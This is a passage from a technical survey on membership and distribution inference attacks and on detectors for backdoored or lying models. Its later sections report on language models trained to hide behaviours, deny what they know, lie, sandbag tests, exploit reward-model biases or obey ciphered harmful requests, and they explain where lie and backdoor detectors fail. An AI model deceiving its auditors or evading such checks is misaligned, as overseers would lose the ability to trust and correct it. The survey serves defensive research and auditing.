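Carlini and colleagues judge attacks by the share of members they flag (the true-positive rate) when they flag very few non-members (a low false-positive rate), because average accuracy can hide serious harm. An attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about every user, but only the first exposes anyone. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, LiRA with 256 shadow models finds 8.4% of members, while the original shadow-model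 attack by Shokri and colleagues finds 0.3%.

### The wrong reference distribution

If the shadow models do not match the target, μ and σ² describe the wrong models. In an invented example, φ for a record averages 2 among OUT models and 5 among IN models, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An attacker who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags the record if φ exceeds 5.09. If the target matches the shadow models and was trained on the record, the attacker correctly flags the record 46% of the time.

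Suppose instead that the target's training raises every φ by 1. The chance of wrongly flagging the record rises to 1.8%, eighteen times what the attacker intended. If the training lowers every φ by 1, false positives almost vanish, but the chance of detecting a real member drops to 14%. A wrong variance can raise the false-positive rate by as much, even when the mean is correct. If the true standard deviation among OUT models is 1.5, the rate is 2.0%.

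An attacker who had some known non-members could correct a uniform shift in φ by moving the threshold. In the offline attack with one variance for all records, such a shift does not change LiRA's ranking of the records. But no single threshold can correct a mismatch that raises φ for some records and lowers it for others.

Most studies set the threshold using the target's own members and non-members, so that the false-positive rate is exactly right. Their results therefore omit the errors that arise when an attacker has to set the threshold from shadow models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) measured those errors by training 256 networks with the same recipe and attacking each in turn. Each attack used a threshold set from the other networks, which was meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.001%.

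The actual rate averaged 0.002% for CIFAR-10 networks that overfitted their training data and 0.033% for networks trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting. A few targets probably account for most of the 0.033% average, since the standard deviation was 0.466 points. If 1% of the candidate records were members, an average of only 67% of the flagged records would be members. These shadow models had the same architecture, settings and data source as the target, and differed from it only in their random seeds and training images.

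### Wrong guesses about the training recipe

Carlini and colleagues also tested the attack with shadow models trained on different images from the target's. The attack worked equally well when the two sets of images did not overlap but came from the same source. When the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates fell. The area under the curve, which averages over all false-positive rates, rose, and the researchers could not explain why.

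They then varied the training recipe, using 64 shadow models per attack. A similar architecture, such as a ResNet half or twice as wide as the target, worked almost as well as the target's own. The choice of optimiser also had little effect. Guessing the wrong data augmentation, meaning the way the owner mirrors, shifts or partly covers the training images, hurt the attack most. A wrong guess affects both how the attacker trains the shadow models and which altered copies of the record the attacker sends as queries.

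Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, studied such guesses systematically. Their targets were pretrained image networks that the owner fine-tunes on 50 or 100 examples per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They defined three threat models:

- The attacker knows the architecture and the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size.
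- The attacker knows only the architecture.
- The attacker knows neither, which the study calls the black-box setting.

Even the black-box attacker can draw data from the same distribution as the target's, so the setting is easier than the one *DREAM* examined.

An attacker who does not know the hyperparameters could tune each shadow model for accuracy, on the assumption that the owner did the same. The researchers call this ACC-LiRA. Their own method, KL-LiRA, looks for settings that make the shadow models behave like the target. It trains shadow models with several candidate settings, approximates the losses of target T and shadow model S on the same data by bell curves, and chooses the setting with the smallest average value of

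$$D(T\,\|\,S)=\frac12\left[\frac{(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2}{\sigma_S^2}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_S^2}-\ln\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_S^2}-1\right]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the means and variances agree.

When the attacker knew the architecture, KL-LiRA found nearly as many members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% as an attack with the true hyperparameters. ACC-LiRA found only a quarter as many, so good accuracy does not ensure that a shadow model behaves like the target on individual records. KL-LiRA also required fewer networks. With 128 shadow models, 20 tuning trials and 16 candidate settings, the paper's formulas give 447 for KL-LiRA and 2,560 for ACC-LiRA.

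At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both attacks lost nearly 93% of their efficacy when the shadow models had a different architecture from the target. An attack that had found 1.5% of members would then find about 0.1%, which is no better than flagging records at random. KL-LiRA still found 75% more members than ACC-LiRA, but the absolute difference was small.

Carlini and colleagues saw only small drops in attack performance, probably because their architectures differed less than those in the later study. The later study's two main networks were a ResNet and a vision transformer, each with its own pretrained features, and this experiment trained only the final layer. An image that is unusual in one network's features may be ordinary in the other's. KL-LiRA cannot correct this because it matches the overall distribution of losses, not the loss on each record.

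### Shadow models that never saw a class

The attacker may also lack a whole category of data. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by the case of auditors who want to check whether an image model was trained on child sexual abuse material. The law severely restricts access to such images, so auditors cannot use them to train shadow models. Similar restrictions can apply to medical records.

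To imitate this situation with harmless data, the researchers trained each target on half of a dataset and gave the attacker the other half, minus one class. They tested membership only for images of the missing class, and repeated this for every class. They used CINIC-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100 with its labels grouped into 20 broader classes. The attack was offline LiRA with 16 shadow models and a single variance.

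A network that has never seen a class learns to give its label a probability near zero. Any confidence the target gives that label then looks suspiciously high, even for images outside its training data, so the attack produces many more false positives. A stricter threshold does not restore the attack's performance. If the OUT average is about equally low for every image in the class, subtracting it barely changes their order, and LiRA ranks them much as a single confidence threshold would. This is consistent with the results on both datasets, where LiRA did about as well as a single threshold and often worse.

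On CIFAR-100, LiRA's true-positive rate averaged 1.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 1% for random flagging. RMIA, a newer attack based on shadow models, often did worse. LiRA did worse still when it compared the target's top two scores, which does not require the missing label.

### Quantile regression as an alternative

Thaker and colleagues recommend quantile regression, an existing attack that has no shadow models. The attacker sends the target images that were not in its training data and records a score for each, here the gap between its two highest outputs. A separate network q then learns to predict, from the image alone, a threshold that only a small share α of non-members' scores exceed. It does so by minimising the pinball loss:

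$$\min_q\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\max\bigl\{\alpha\,(q(x)-s),\;(1-\alpha)\,(s-q(x))\bigr\}\Bigr]$$

Here x is an image and s is the target's score on it. With α at 1%, the loss penalises a threshold that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so training pushes q up to the level that 1% of non-members exceed. An image whose score exceeds its threshold counts as a member. For stability, the researchers trained q to predict a mean and variance for each image and calculated the threshold from those.

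The attacker does not need to guess how the owner trained the target, because q learns from the target's own scores. The method can work on a missing class if the features that make an image easy or hard are similar across classes. On CIFAR-100, its true-positive rate averaged 3.8% at a 1% false-positive rate, 2.7 times LiRA's, and on one class it reached 11 times LiRA's. The single-class result is less reliable because each class had only about 500 non-members, so the 1% false-positive rate depended on five images. On CINIC-10, which had about 9,000 non-members per class, quantile regression was only slightly better than LiRA.

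Thaker and colleagues also tested quantile regression on ImageNet, with 100 to 900 of its 1,000 classes missing from the attacker's data. The true-positive rate on the missing classes stayed near 3.8%, compared with 9.0% over the whole dataset when the attacker had every class.

They also proved that q keeps its intended false-positive rate on new data if the ratio of the new data's density to the old data's is a linear function of the features that q computes. The condition allows unfamiliar images only if their features are familiar, so it rules out the missing support that makes importance weighting fail. In an approximate check, the linear fit was worst on CINIC-10, where the method also had its smallest advantage. The theorem does not cover how many members the attack finds. The researchers measured the false-positive rate using known non-members of the missing class, so an auditor with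 no examples of that class could not confirm it.

Pradhan and colleagues found that when only the hyperparameters are unknown, both ACC-LiRA and KL-LiRA beat quantile regression at low false-positive rates. Shadow models with imperfect settings can still perform the target's task, unlike shadow models missing one of its classes.

### The KL-divergence attack on training distributions

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, examined attacks that infer a property of the whole training set. Their attacker has to decide between two possible training distributions, for example one with 50% women and one with 20%. The attacker trains 50 shadow models on each and sends every model and the target the same set of records X. The distance between a shadow model N and the target M is the average KL divergence between their predictions:

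$$d(N,M)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{c}N(x)_c\,\log\frac{N(x)_c}{M(x)_c}$$

N(x)_c is the probability that N gives to class c for record x. The attacker then takes one shadow model from each group and calculates

$$\lambda_{ij}=d(M_0^i,M)-d(M_1^j,M)$$

A positive value means the target is closer to the model from the second group. Adding up λ over all 2,500 pairs shows which group is closer on average. In practice, the researchers used a random 80% of the pairs, rescaled the differences and took a vote across the pairs.

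The subtraction partly protects the attack against mismatch, because if the wrong architecture moves both groups equally far from the target, the extra distance cancels out. The wrong architecture still harms the attack when it affects one group more than the other, or when the shadow models barely respond to the trait.

When the shadow models had the same architecture as the target, the KL attack was much more accurate than an earlier attack that, like kennen-o, trains a classifier on joined predictions. The target predicted income from census records, and the hidden property was the share of women. The KL attack distinguished a 50% share from the other shares tested, between 0% and 100%, with an average accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 54.4% for the earlier attack and 50% for guessing.

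### Crossing target and shadow architectures

Suri and colleagues repeated the census test with every combination of four model types. A perceptron here is a plain feed-forward network. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with average leakage in brackets. Leakage is the number of records an attacker would have to draw directly from the training distribution to guess equally well.

| Shadow models | Target: random forest | Target: linear | Target: two-layer perceptron | Target: three-layer perceptron |
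|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.1 (12.0) | 93.2 (13.5) | 69.7 (0.9) | 69.3 (0.8) |
| Linear | 78.9 (1.7) | 100.0 (25.9) | 56.6 (0.3) | 56.3 (0.3) |
| Two-layer perceptron | 86.7 (5.4) | 76.4 (3.7) | 82.5 (4.2) | 82.2 (4.0) |
| Three-layer perceptron | 85.6 (4.9) | 80.8 (5.4) | 82.7 (4.3) | 81.1 (3.8) |

Swapping one perceptron for the other changes accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Using linear shadow models against a perceptron lowers accuracy to about 56%, close to guessing. An auditor who tried only linear shadow models would conclude that the perceptron reveals almost nothing about the share of women.

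The researchers attribute the pattern to learning capacity, the complexity of the relationships a model can learn. They group the two perceptrons together and the random forest with the linear model. Average accuracy is 86.9% when target and shadow models belong to the same group and 72.7% when they do not. But capacity does not explain the results for random-forest targets, which both perceptrons imitate better than the linear model does.

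Perceptron shadow models are at least 76% accurate against linear targets, whereas linear shadow models fail against perceptrons. Three-layer perceptrons would be the safest choice for an attacker who did not know the target's type, because their accuracy never falls below 80.8%. This conclusion is based on one dataset and one property, and the attacker's records always came from the same source as the target's.

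### Other feature extractors and label-only answers

Many image classifiers consist of a pretrained network, called a feature extractor, and a small model trained on its output. Suri and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker used a feature extractor and the target did not. The target estimated age from X-rays of hands, and the attacker tried to infer the share of female patients. The attack's accuracy averaged 96.7% when both used the same extractor, and was 91.2% when the target was a DenseNet trained from scratch. Equivalent leakage fell from about 16 records to 6.

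The loss was greater for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The attack's accuracy fell from 85.3% with matching networks to 71.0% when the attacker's models used a face-recognition network as their extractor, and leakage fell from 3.2 records to 0.5. The different extractor may not fully explain the loss, because networks built on it were also less accurate at their own task, at about 82% compared with 92%.

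In the third test, the target returned only a label. The attacker can assign the chosen class a probability of 0.99 rather than 1, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.3% on the census data, from 85.3% to 77.8% on the celebrity photographs and from 99.8% to 96.3% in an X-ray test with age as the hidden property. Querying ten slightly altered copies of each record and averaging the labels recovered between 0.8 and 3.2 percentage points.

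Kennen-o's performance fell far more when it received only top labels, because nearly all its digit classifiers gave the same labels. Labels are more informative when models disagree more often, and changing the share of women in the training data presumably changes some of the labels. Withholding probabilities is therefore a weak defence against distribution inference, at least for models like these.

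### What a failed attack says about safety

Wrong guesses about the target do little harm to an attack when the shadow models still respond to the data as the target does. In these experiments, shadow models did so even when they were trained on non-overlapping data from the same source, used another optimiser, or had a closely related architecture. An unrelated architecture, the wrong augmentation or a missing class can make an attack fail even though the target leaks private information.

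A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe if the attacker's shadow models did not match the target. Suppose half of all models leak, a matched attack exposes 90% of those and a mismatched one exposes 10%, and neither raises false alarms. The chance that the model leaks is then 9% after a failed matched attack, but 47% after a failed mismatched one, only slightly below the initial 50%.

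An auditor can estimate this weakness in advance by making a grid like the one for the census data. They train a few stand-in targets with different plausible training recipes, attack each one using shadow models trained with the other recipes, and count how often the attacks miss known leaks. The estimate applies only to the recipes they tried.

An attack that succeeds with mismatched shadow models still proves a leak to a developer, who knows which records were in the training data and can check every flagged one. An outside auditor usually cannot check, and a missing class makes the attack more likely to wrongly flag records as training data.

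Differential privacy avoids the problem of choosing an attacker. It adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, which gives a bound on every possible membership attack:

$$\text{TPR}\le\min\left\{e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta,\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\text{FPR})\right\}$$

TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than 0.27% of members. With ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, so the formula provides almost no guarantee. Pradhan and colleagues' attacks did poorly against models trained with ε = 8, performing well below even a tighter theoretical limit. Those models may be safer than the theory can prove, or a better attack may exist.

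### The case for a matched attacker

These results are a reason to test a model against an attacker whose shadow models match it as closely as possible, even if no real attacker would know so much. Carlini and colleagues argue that privacy should be judged by the worst case, because reliably exposing even a few people in a sensitive dataset is a violation. Attackers may also find ways around what they don't know. KL-LiRA made up for unknown hyperparameters, and a metamodel may identify the architecture. The developer already has the code, settings and data, so a matched test needs only computing time.

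Jebreel and colleagues object that such tests exaggerate the danger because they usually attack overfitted models, set the threshold with the target's own labels and assume that half of all candidate records are members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.3% of members in their overfitted CIFAR-10 networks, 2.7% when they added precautions against overfitting, and 0.5% when they also started from a pretrained network.

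This is a good argument for testing models like those people deploy, but not for assuming a poorly informed attacker. Jebreel and colleagues themselves assume an attacker with 256 shadow models, data from the target's distribution and a close approximation of its architecture and settings, and withhold only the information that would reveal the answers.

Even when the shadow models match the target, an attack can miss vulnerable records. LiRA reduces each model's response to a single number and assumes these numbers follow a bell curve, so a better attack could find more. Its findings also vary by chance. When Jebreel and colleagues repeated an audit of CIFAR-10 twelve times with different random seeds, the runs flagged about 1,550 images each on average, but 4,833 different images in total. Some of the extra images may be false positives, but a developer who protected only the records flagged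 in one run could leave others exposed.

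## Auditors tested on unfamiliar models

Oh and colleagues could train thousands of networks with each optimiser, but real models with a confirmed backdoor are rare. Auditors who look for backdoors therefore plant flaws in ordinary models and train their detectors on those. The training population contains only the kinds of flaw the auditors thought of. A target falls outside this population if somebody planted its flaw in a new way, or if the flaw is natural, meaning it arose by accident during training.

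When flawed models are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models in an online store have a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the clean models. It flags 9 models with a backdoor and about 500 without, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. The studies below mostly use test collections in which at least half the cases are flawed, so their scores do not reflect this problem.

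### Jumbo learning and query tuning

Xu and colleagues first published Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a backdoor detector, in 2019. They call a model with a backdoor a Trojaned model. Their example is a traffic-sign classifier that works normally except that it classifies a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Ordinary test images would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them has the sticker.

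An attacker can plant such a backdoor by adding a trigger pattern to some of the training images and giving those images a false label. To cover many possible attacks, Xu and colleagues use jumbo learning, which draws the trigger and the label at random and trains a shadow model on each draw. A training image x with label y becomes

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\bigl((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\bigr),\qquad y'=y_t$$

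The mask m is 1 for the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, α its transparency, and y_t the false label. The share of images to poison is also random, between 5% and 50%.

For each task, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 Trojaned shadow models and 2,048 clean ones. They assumed that the auditor has a dataset only 2% the size of the full training set, so the shadow models were much weaker than the targets. On CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, clean shadow models averaged 39% accuracy and clean targets 61%.

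MNTD's reader is a small neural network that takes a model's outputs on ten queries, joined into one vector as in kennen-o. A Trojaned model behaves like a clean one on most inputs, so random queries are not ideal. Query tuning adjusts the queries and the reader together, as kennen-io does, to separate Trojaned from clean shadow models as well as possible. For digit classifiers, preparation took about 14 hours and checking a target took about 3 milliseconds.

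### MNTD on unforeseen Trojans

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on classifiers of images, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The average AUC was 97% for the kinds of attack that jumbo learning samples.

They also tried attacks that it does not sample. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every class to the next one, so a 3 is classified as a 4. A parameter attack alters a trained model's weights without changing its original training data. A latent attack plants a backdoor that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. The table gives AUCs in percent for the two image tasks.

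| Difference from the shadow models | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None: small patch as trigger | 99.8 | 92.0 |
| None: faint pattern over the whole image | >99.9 | 95.5 |
| Five new trigger shapes | 96.7–99.9 | 89.4–97.6 |
| All-to-all attack | >99.9 | 98.6 |
| Parameter attack | >99.9 | 98.9 |
| Latent attack | 99.1 | 92.8 |
| Shadow models trained on another dataset, small patch | 98.8 | 83.4 |
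| Shadow models trained on another dataset, faint pattern | 99.6 | 93.8 |

The unforeseen attacks hardly lowered the AUC, and on CIFAR-10 some were easier to detect than the familiar ones. The latent attack is especially good evidence of generalisation because its inventors published it after Xu and colleagues first described MNTD, so nobody could have designed the detector around it.

However, these attacks partly resemble those in the training population, because in every one the trigger is a fixed pattern laid over the input. The new shapes, such as an apple and a heart, cover more pixels than the small patches used in training. But about a fifth of the Trojaned shadow models had triggers covering the whole image, so the new sizes fall within the range seen in training. A trigger that bends the image instead of covering part of it would not fit the formula. Xu and colleagues acknowledge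 that the formula does not capture every Trojan, and suggest adding new kinds to the sampling as they appear.

MNTD may also have learned to detect altered training data in general rather than backdoors specifically. The clean shadow models differed from one another only in their random starting weights, whereas every Trojaned one was trained on altered data, so a metamodel could separate the two groups by detecting signs of any alteration. It would then raise false alarms about harmless models trained on badly labelled images. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the clean target models were as uniform as the clean shadow models. A fairer test would include clean models trained on noisy data.

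Training on planted examples still helped. Xu and colleagues also trained a version on clean models alone, and this version flags any target that differs from those models. It did well on electricity records, but no better than guessing on film reviews and on digit classifiers with a faint trigger.

### New architectures and new data

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on unfamiliar architectures using six network designs trained to tell dogs from cats. They took each design in turn as the target and trained MNTD on 64 shadow models of each of the other five. (They report 640 shadow models in total, but five times 64 is 320.) The AUC ranged from 81% to 90% and averaged 85%.

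With only 32 targets per design, each of these AUCs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the differences between designs mean little. The AUCs were no higher for designs with a close relative among the others, although a relative might have helped. The two ResNets and two DenseNets averaged 84%, while the two designs without a close relative averaged 87%. Xu and colleagues give no score for familiar designs on this task, so we can't tell how much of the gap from 100% comes from the new architecture and how much from the harder task.

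For the last two rows of the table, the shadow models were trained on other data, with USPS digits replacing MNIST and TinyImageNet photographs replacing CIFAR-10. The largest loss was 8.5 points, far less than *DREAM* found when kennen-style metamodels were tested on models trained on new data.

One likely reason is that a backdoor changes a model's behaviour more than a choice of optimiser does. Another is how each study measured performance. The AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the targets, so it does not fall if new data raises every model's score by the same amount. In the invented entropy example, a metamodel trained on shallow networks classified only 53% of deep ones correctly. But its AUC on the deep networks would be 99.98%, because deep networks with dropout still have higher entropy than deep networks without it.

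MNTD's AUCs show that the information persists when the data or architecture changes, but not that an auditor could set a threshold that works. A real auditor with one target has to choose a threshold without seeing where the target ranks among similar models.

### TrojAI detectors on one another's rounds

TrojAI, the United States intelligence programme on backdoor detection, held its competition in rounds. In each round, the organisers gave the teams labelled models to train on and ran the submitted detectors on models the teams could not inspect. The training collections were often small. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), one object-detection round supplied 144 training models in two architectures and another supplied 121 in three. The final "holdout" set in each round consisted of models withheld from the teams, but their architectures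 were not necessarily new.

The evaluators measured generalisation separately, by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Reese and colleagues report mixed results. One team's Round 3 detectors did well on Round 3 but poorly on Rounds 2 and 4, and another team's Round 4 detectors did well on Round 4 but not on the earlier rounds. A third team improved with experience. Its Round 2 detectors did poorly on Round 4, but some of its Round 4 detectors also did well on Round 2 and reasonably well on Round 3. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. The other two teams' results show that a detector could do well in its own round without generalising to others.

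TrojAI scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so its scores can make generalisation look worse than an AUC would. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. Some detectors in Round 3 output only 10% or 90% as the probability of a backdoor. Such a detector has to be right more than 73% of the time to beat 0.69, so on unfamiliar models it can look useless even when its outputs contain some information.

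Detectors could also overfit within a round. In Round 4, the third team's early submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training models but much better on the hidden ones, and passed the threshold for beating the round.

Switching tasks was harder still, and the evaluators could not run most detectors on models built for another task or type of data. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work on image models often fail on language models, and that the teams had to do considerable work to adapt them. The most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which searches each model for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Detectors that looked for statistical anomalies in the weights were faster, but did best on small models. Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language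 models an unsolved problem.

### Lie detection with unrelated questions

Auditors also check language models for lying. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count a false answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when asked normally. Their detector is a small metamodel. After a suspect statement, the auditor asks 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to it, resetting the conversation after each one. A logistic regression then turns the answers into a probability that the statement was a lie.

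Some of the questions are about lying and some are simple questions of fact. Others have no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The idea is that a model that has just lied will answer them differently from one that has not.

The researchers trained the detector on a single model, GPT-3.5, which they prompted to lie or to tell the truth. They collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 true answers, used 70% of them for training, and then tested the detector elsewhere without retraining it.

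| What changed | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | New questions to GPT-3.5 | about 1.00 |
| Topic | Whole categories left out of training | over 0.99 |
| Kind of lie | Lies about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Kind of lie | Lies that serve a goal, such as making a sale | 0.76 |
| Kind of lie | Wrong answers copied from a pattern in the examples | 0.69 |
| Kind of lie | Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |
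| Base model | Alpaca-7B, prompted to lie | 0.88 |
| Base model | Vicuna-7B, prompted to lie | 0.80 |
| Base model and method | Four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie | 0.94–1.00 |
| Base model and method | Four versions of LLaMA-30B fine-tuned to lie | 0.75–1.00 |
| Base model and method | Five versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to lie | 0.46–1.00 |

In these tests, a new kind of lie lowered the detector's AUC more than a new base model did. Moving from GPT-3.5 to Alpaca or Vicuna with the same prompts lowered it by 0.12 to 0.20, while moving from prompted lies to goal-directed ones on GPT-3.5 lowered it by about 0.24. When a model lied by agreeing with a mistaken user, the detector ranked its lies as slightly more honest than its true answers. Replacing each yes or no answer with the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" raised the AUC on these lies to 0.74, but this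 requires a target that reveals probabilities.

The five versions of LLaMA-7B share a base model and differ only in how the researchers fine-tuned them, yet their scores range from useless to perfect. A single test on a new base model therefore gives weak evidence about that base model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that the detector's output closely follows the chance that the model will lie again, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. The detector can raise a false alarm about a model that is set to lie but has not yet done so, and can miss a lie by a model that will be honest from then on. They concede that some of their tests would need a different threshold, and that finding it takes labelled data from the new setting.

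### From prompted lies to trained lies

Auditors worry most about models that have learned during training to hide something. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether lie detectors still work on such models. Their detectors included a version of Pacchiardi and colleagues' classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no", two probes of the target's internal activations, and a language model that judges the target's written reasoning.

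The researchers fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen to produce 13 usable models, each trained to hide one of seven behaviours. One model assumes that every user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender, although its written reasoning describes the user as female.

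The classifier and the two probes had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 (chance is 0.5) when the corresponding base models were prompted to lie. On the trained models, the classifier and the older probe fell to about 0.5, and the new probe to 0.65. Both tests used the same base models, so the whole drop comes from the change in how the models came to lie.

The link with future lying may explain why the classifier failed. A model that hides one fact, and has no instruction to lie in its prompt, will probably answer unrelated questions normally. The judge of written reasoning did much better, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues chose models whose hidden beliefs appear in their reasoning, which they acknowledge favours the judge.

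Training a lie detector on more kinds of lie does not necessarily help it detect unfamiliar kinds. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) provoked lies from models in 12 settings, for example by telling a chess program that it would be shut down if it played too well. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to classify such transcripts, training on half the kinds of lie and testing on the other half. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on unfamiliar ones, barely better than the same model with a good prompt and no fine-tuning. Combining datasets did not improve the result on unfamiliar kinds.

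How well detectors transferred in that study depended on surface similarity. A detector trained on models that falsely claimed they could not produce ASCII art also recognised models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve claims of inability. Training on factual lies did not help detect lies told while playing a role. Varied training worked better for jumbo learning, perhaps because every Trojan in its tests used the same kind of trigger, whereas different lies may have no common feature.

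### Adapters trained on hundreds of planted behaviours

Some auditors train the target to describe itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built 682 models in eight categories by fine-tuning copies of one base model. Each had a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or making spelling worse when asked to correct it. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights which, when added to any of these models, makes it state its planted behaviour. Training minimises

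$$\mathcal L(A)=-\,\mathbb E_{(M_i,x,y)}\bigl[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

M is the base model, Δ_i is the change that planted behaviour i, and A is the adapter. x is a question about whether the model does anything unusual, and y is the correct description. As with kennen, the average covers only the training population. The auditor must add weights to the target, so the method does not work on a black box.

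The clearest measure of the drop comes from adapters for Qwen3-14B. Models with the adapter correctly described new behaviours in familiar categories 64.4% of the time, but the rate was only about 10% on *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were also trained not to confess. Adding categories to the training population kept improving the rate for familiar categories, but the *AuditBench* rate stopped rising after five.

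Results were better with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger base model. An AI agent using the adapter to investigate the AuditBench models identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% when using the next-best tool. The agent could make ten guesses per model, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right, so a run could succeed even with nine wrong guesses.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the Llama adapters on models that other researchers had designed or built:

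- Nine models had learned to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. Five guesses based on the adapter's reports included the problem in 57.8% of runs, although the reports never mentioned a cipher.
- One model had learned to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. With the adapter it admitted 16 of 52 such habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated the goal behind them.
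- Two models deliberately underperformed on tests. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses mentioned this kind of behaviour, but so did 15.8% of the responses from AuditBench models that do not underperform.

The method is generally prone to false reports. When the researchers added the adapter to the unaltered base model, it often reported behaviours from the training population that it did not have. The choice of training models also affects what the adapter misses. Including 100 models with harmless roles in training lowered the rate of correct reports on one group of misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%.

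All of these tests involve new behaviours on a familiar base model. An adapter works only on models fine-tuned from the base it was made for, so auditing models built on a different base means planting hundreds of behaviours in that base and training a new adapter. The unrelated-question classifier doesn't require this work because it uses only a model's answers.

A later study, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), found that introspection adapters are inconsistent even on a familiar base model. Across seven hidden behaviours and one control, their success ranged from near-perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and the fine-tuning settings. The study proposes training a separate adapter for each target on that target's own fine-tuning data, but an outside auditor would seldom have this data.

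### Whether planted flaws can stand in for natural ones

Planted flaws are useful in practice because auditors have little else to work with. Even Cooney and colleagues, who criticise existing planted models, agree that nobody has real examples of the highly capable, misaligned models that matter most. With a planted flaw, the auditor also knows the right answer. This let Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compare many methods in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They found that fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompting for honesty worked best.

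Supporters can also point to successful transfer. MNTD detected attacks outside its sampling scheme, and introspection adapters exposed some behaviours that other teams had planted using other methods. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that lies produced on request are an easy source of training data, because their detector had some success with lies that served a goal. Detectors can also be useful without being conclusive. Cooney and colleagues find it plausible that lie detectors will be one helpful tool among many (the "weak hope"), but think the "strong hope", that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, is well out of reach.

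Critics reply that a detector may learn to recognise signs that a behaviour was planted. AuditBench's models were fine-tuned either on conversations that show the behaviour or on documents that describe it. Its makers report that the training method can make a model systematically easier or harder to audit, and that simple tools can recover the training data of some models fine-tuned on documents. A natural flaw would not leave the same traces. Shenoy and colleagues tried to remove such cues, for instance by mixing in ordinary conversations, but their results suggest that the adapter works best on recent changes. In two tests, models with the adapter reported a behaviour 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers planted it after training the adapter, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the base model already had it during that training.

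A second objection is that the planted flaw may not be the intended one. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It might instead have acquired a false belief, or learned to repeat the claim without believing anything about it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of published models and found little evidence that most of them hold beliefs that contradict their supposed lies. If so, a detector that fails on them may not have missed any lies. Hopkins and colleagues had similar trouble with lies they elicited by prompting. A second check by another language model changed about a quarter of their labels.

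This objection is much weaker for backdoors, because an auditor can confirm a planted backdoor by showing the model the trigger but cannot confirm a belief so directly. The labels of Trojaned models are therefore trustworthy, although those of clean models may not be. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary training often produces natural Trojans, for example when a classifier learns to associate cows with grass, and that attackers could exploit them. A detector trained on such models with the label "clean" learns to ignore natural Trojans.

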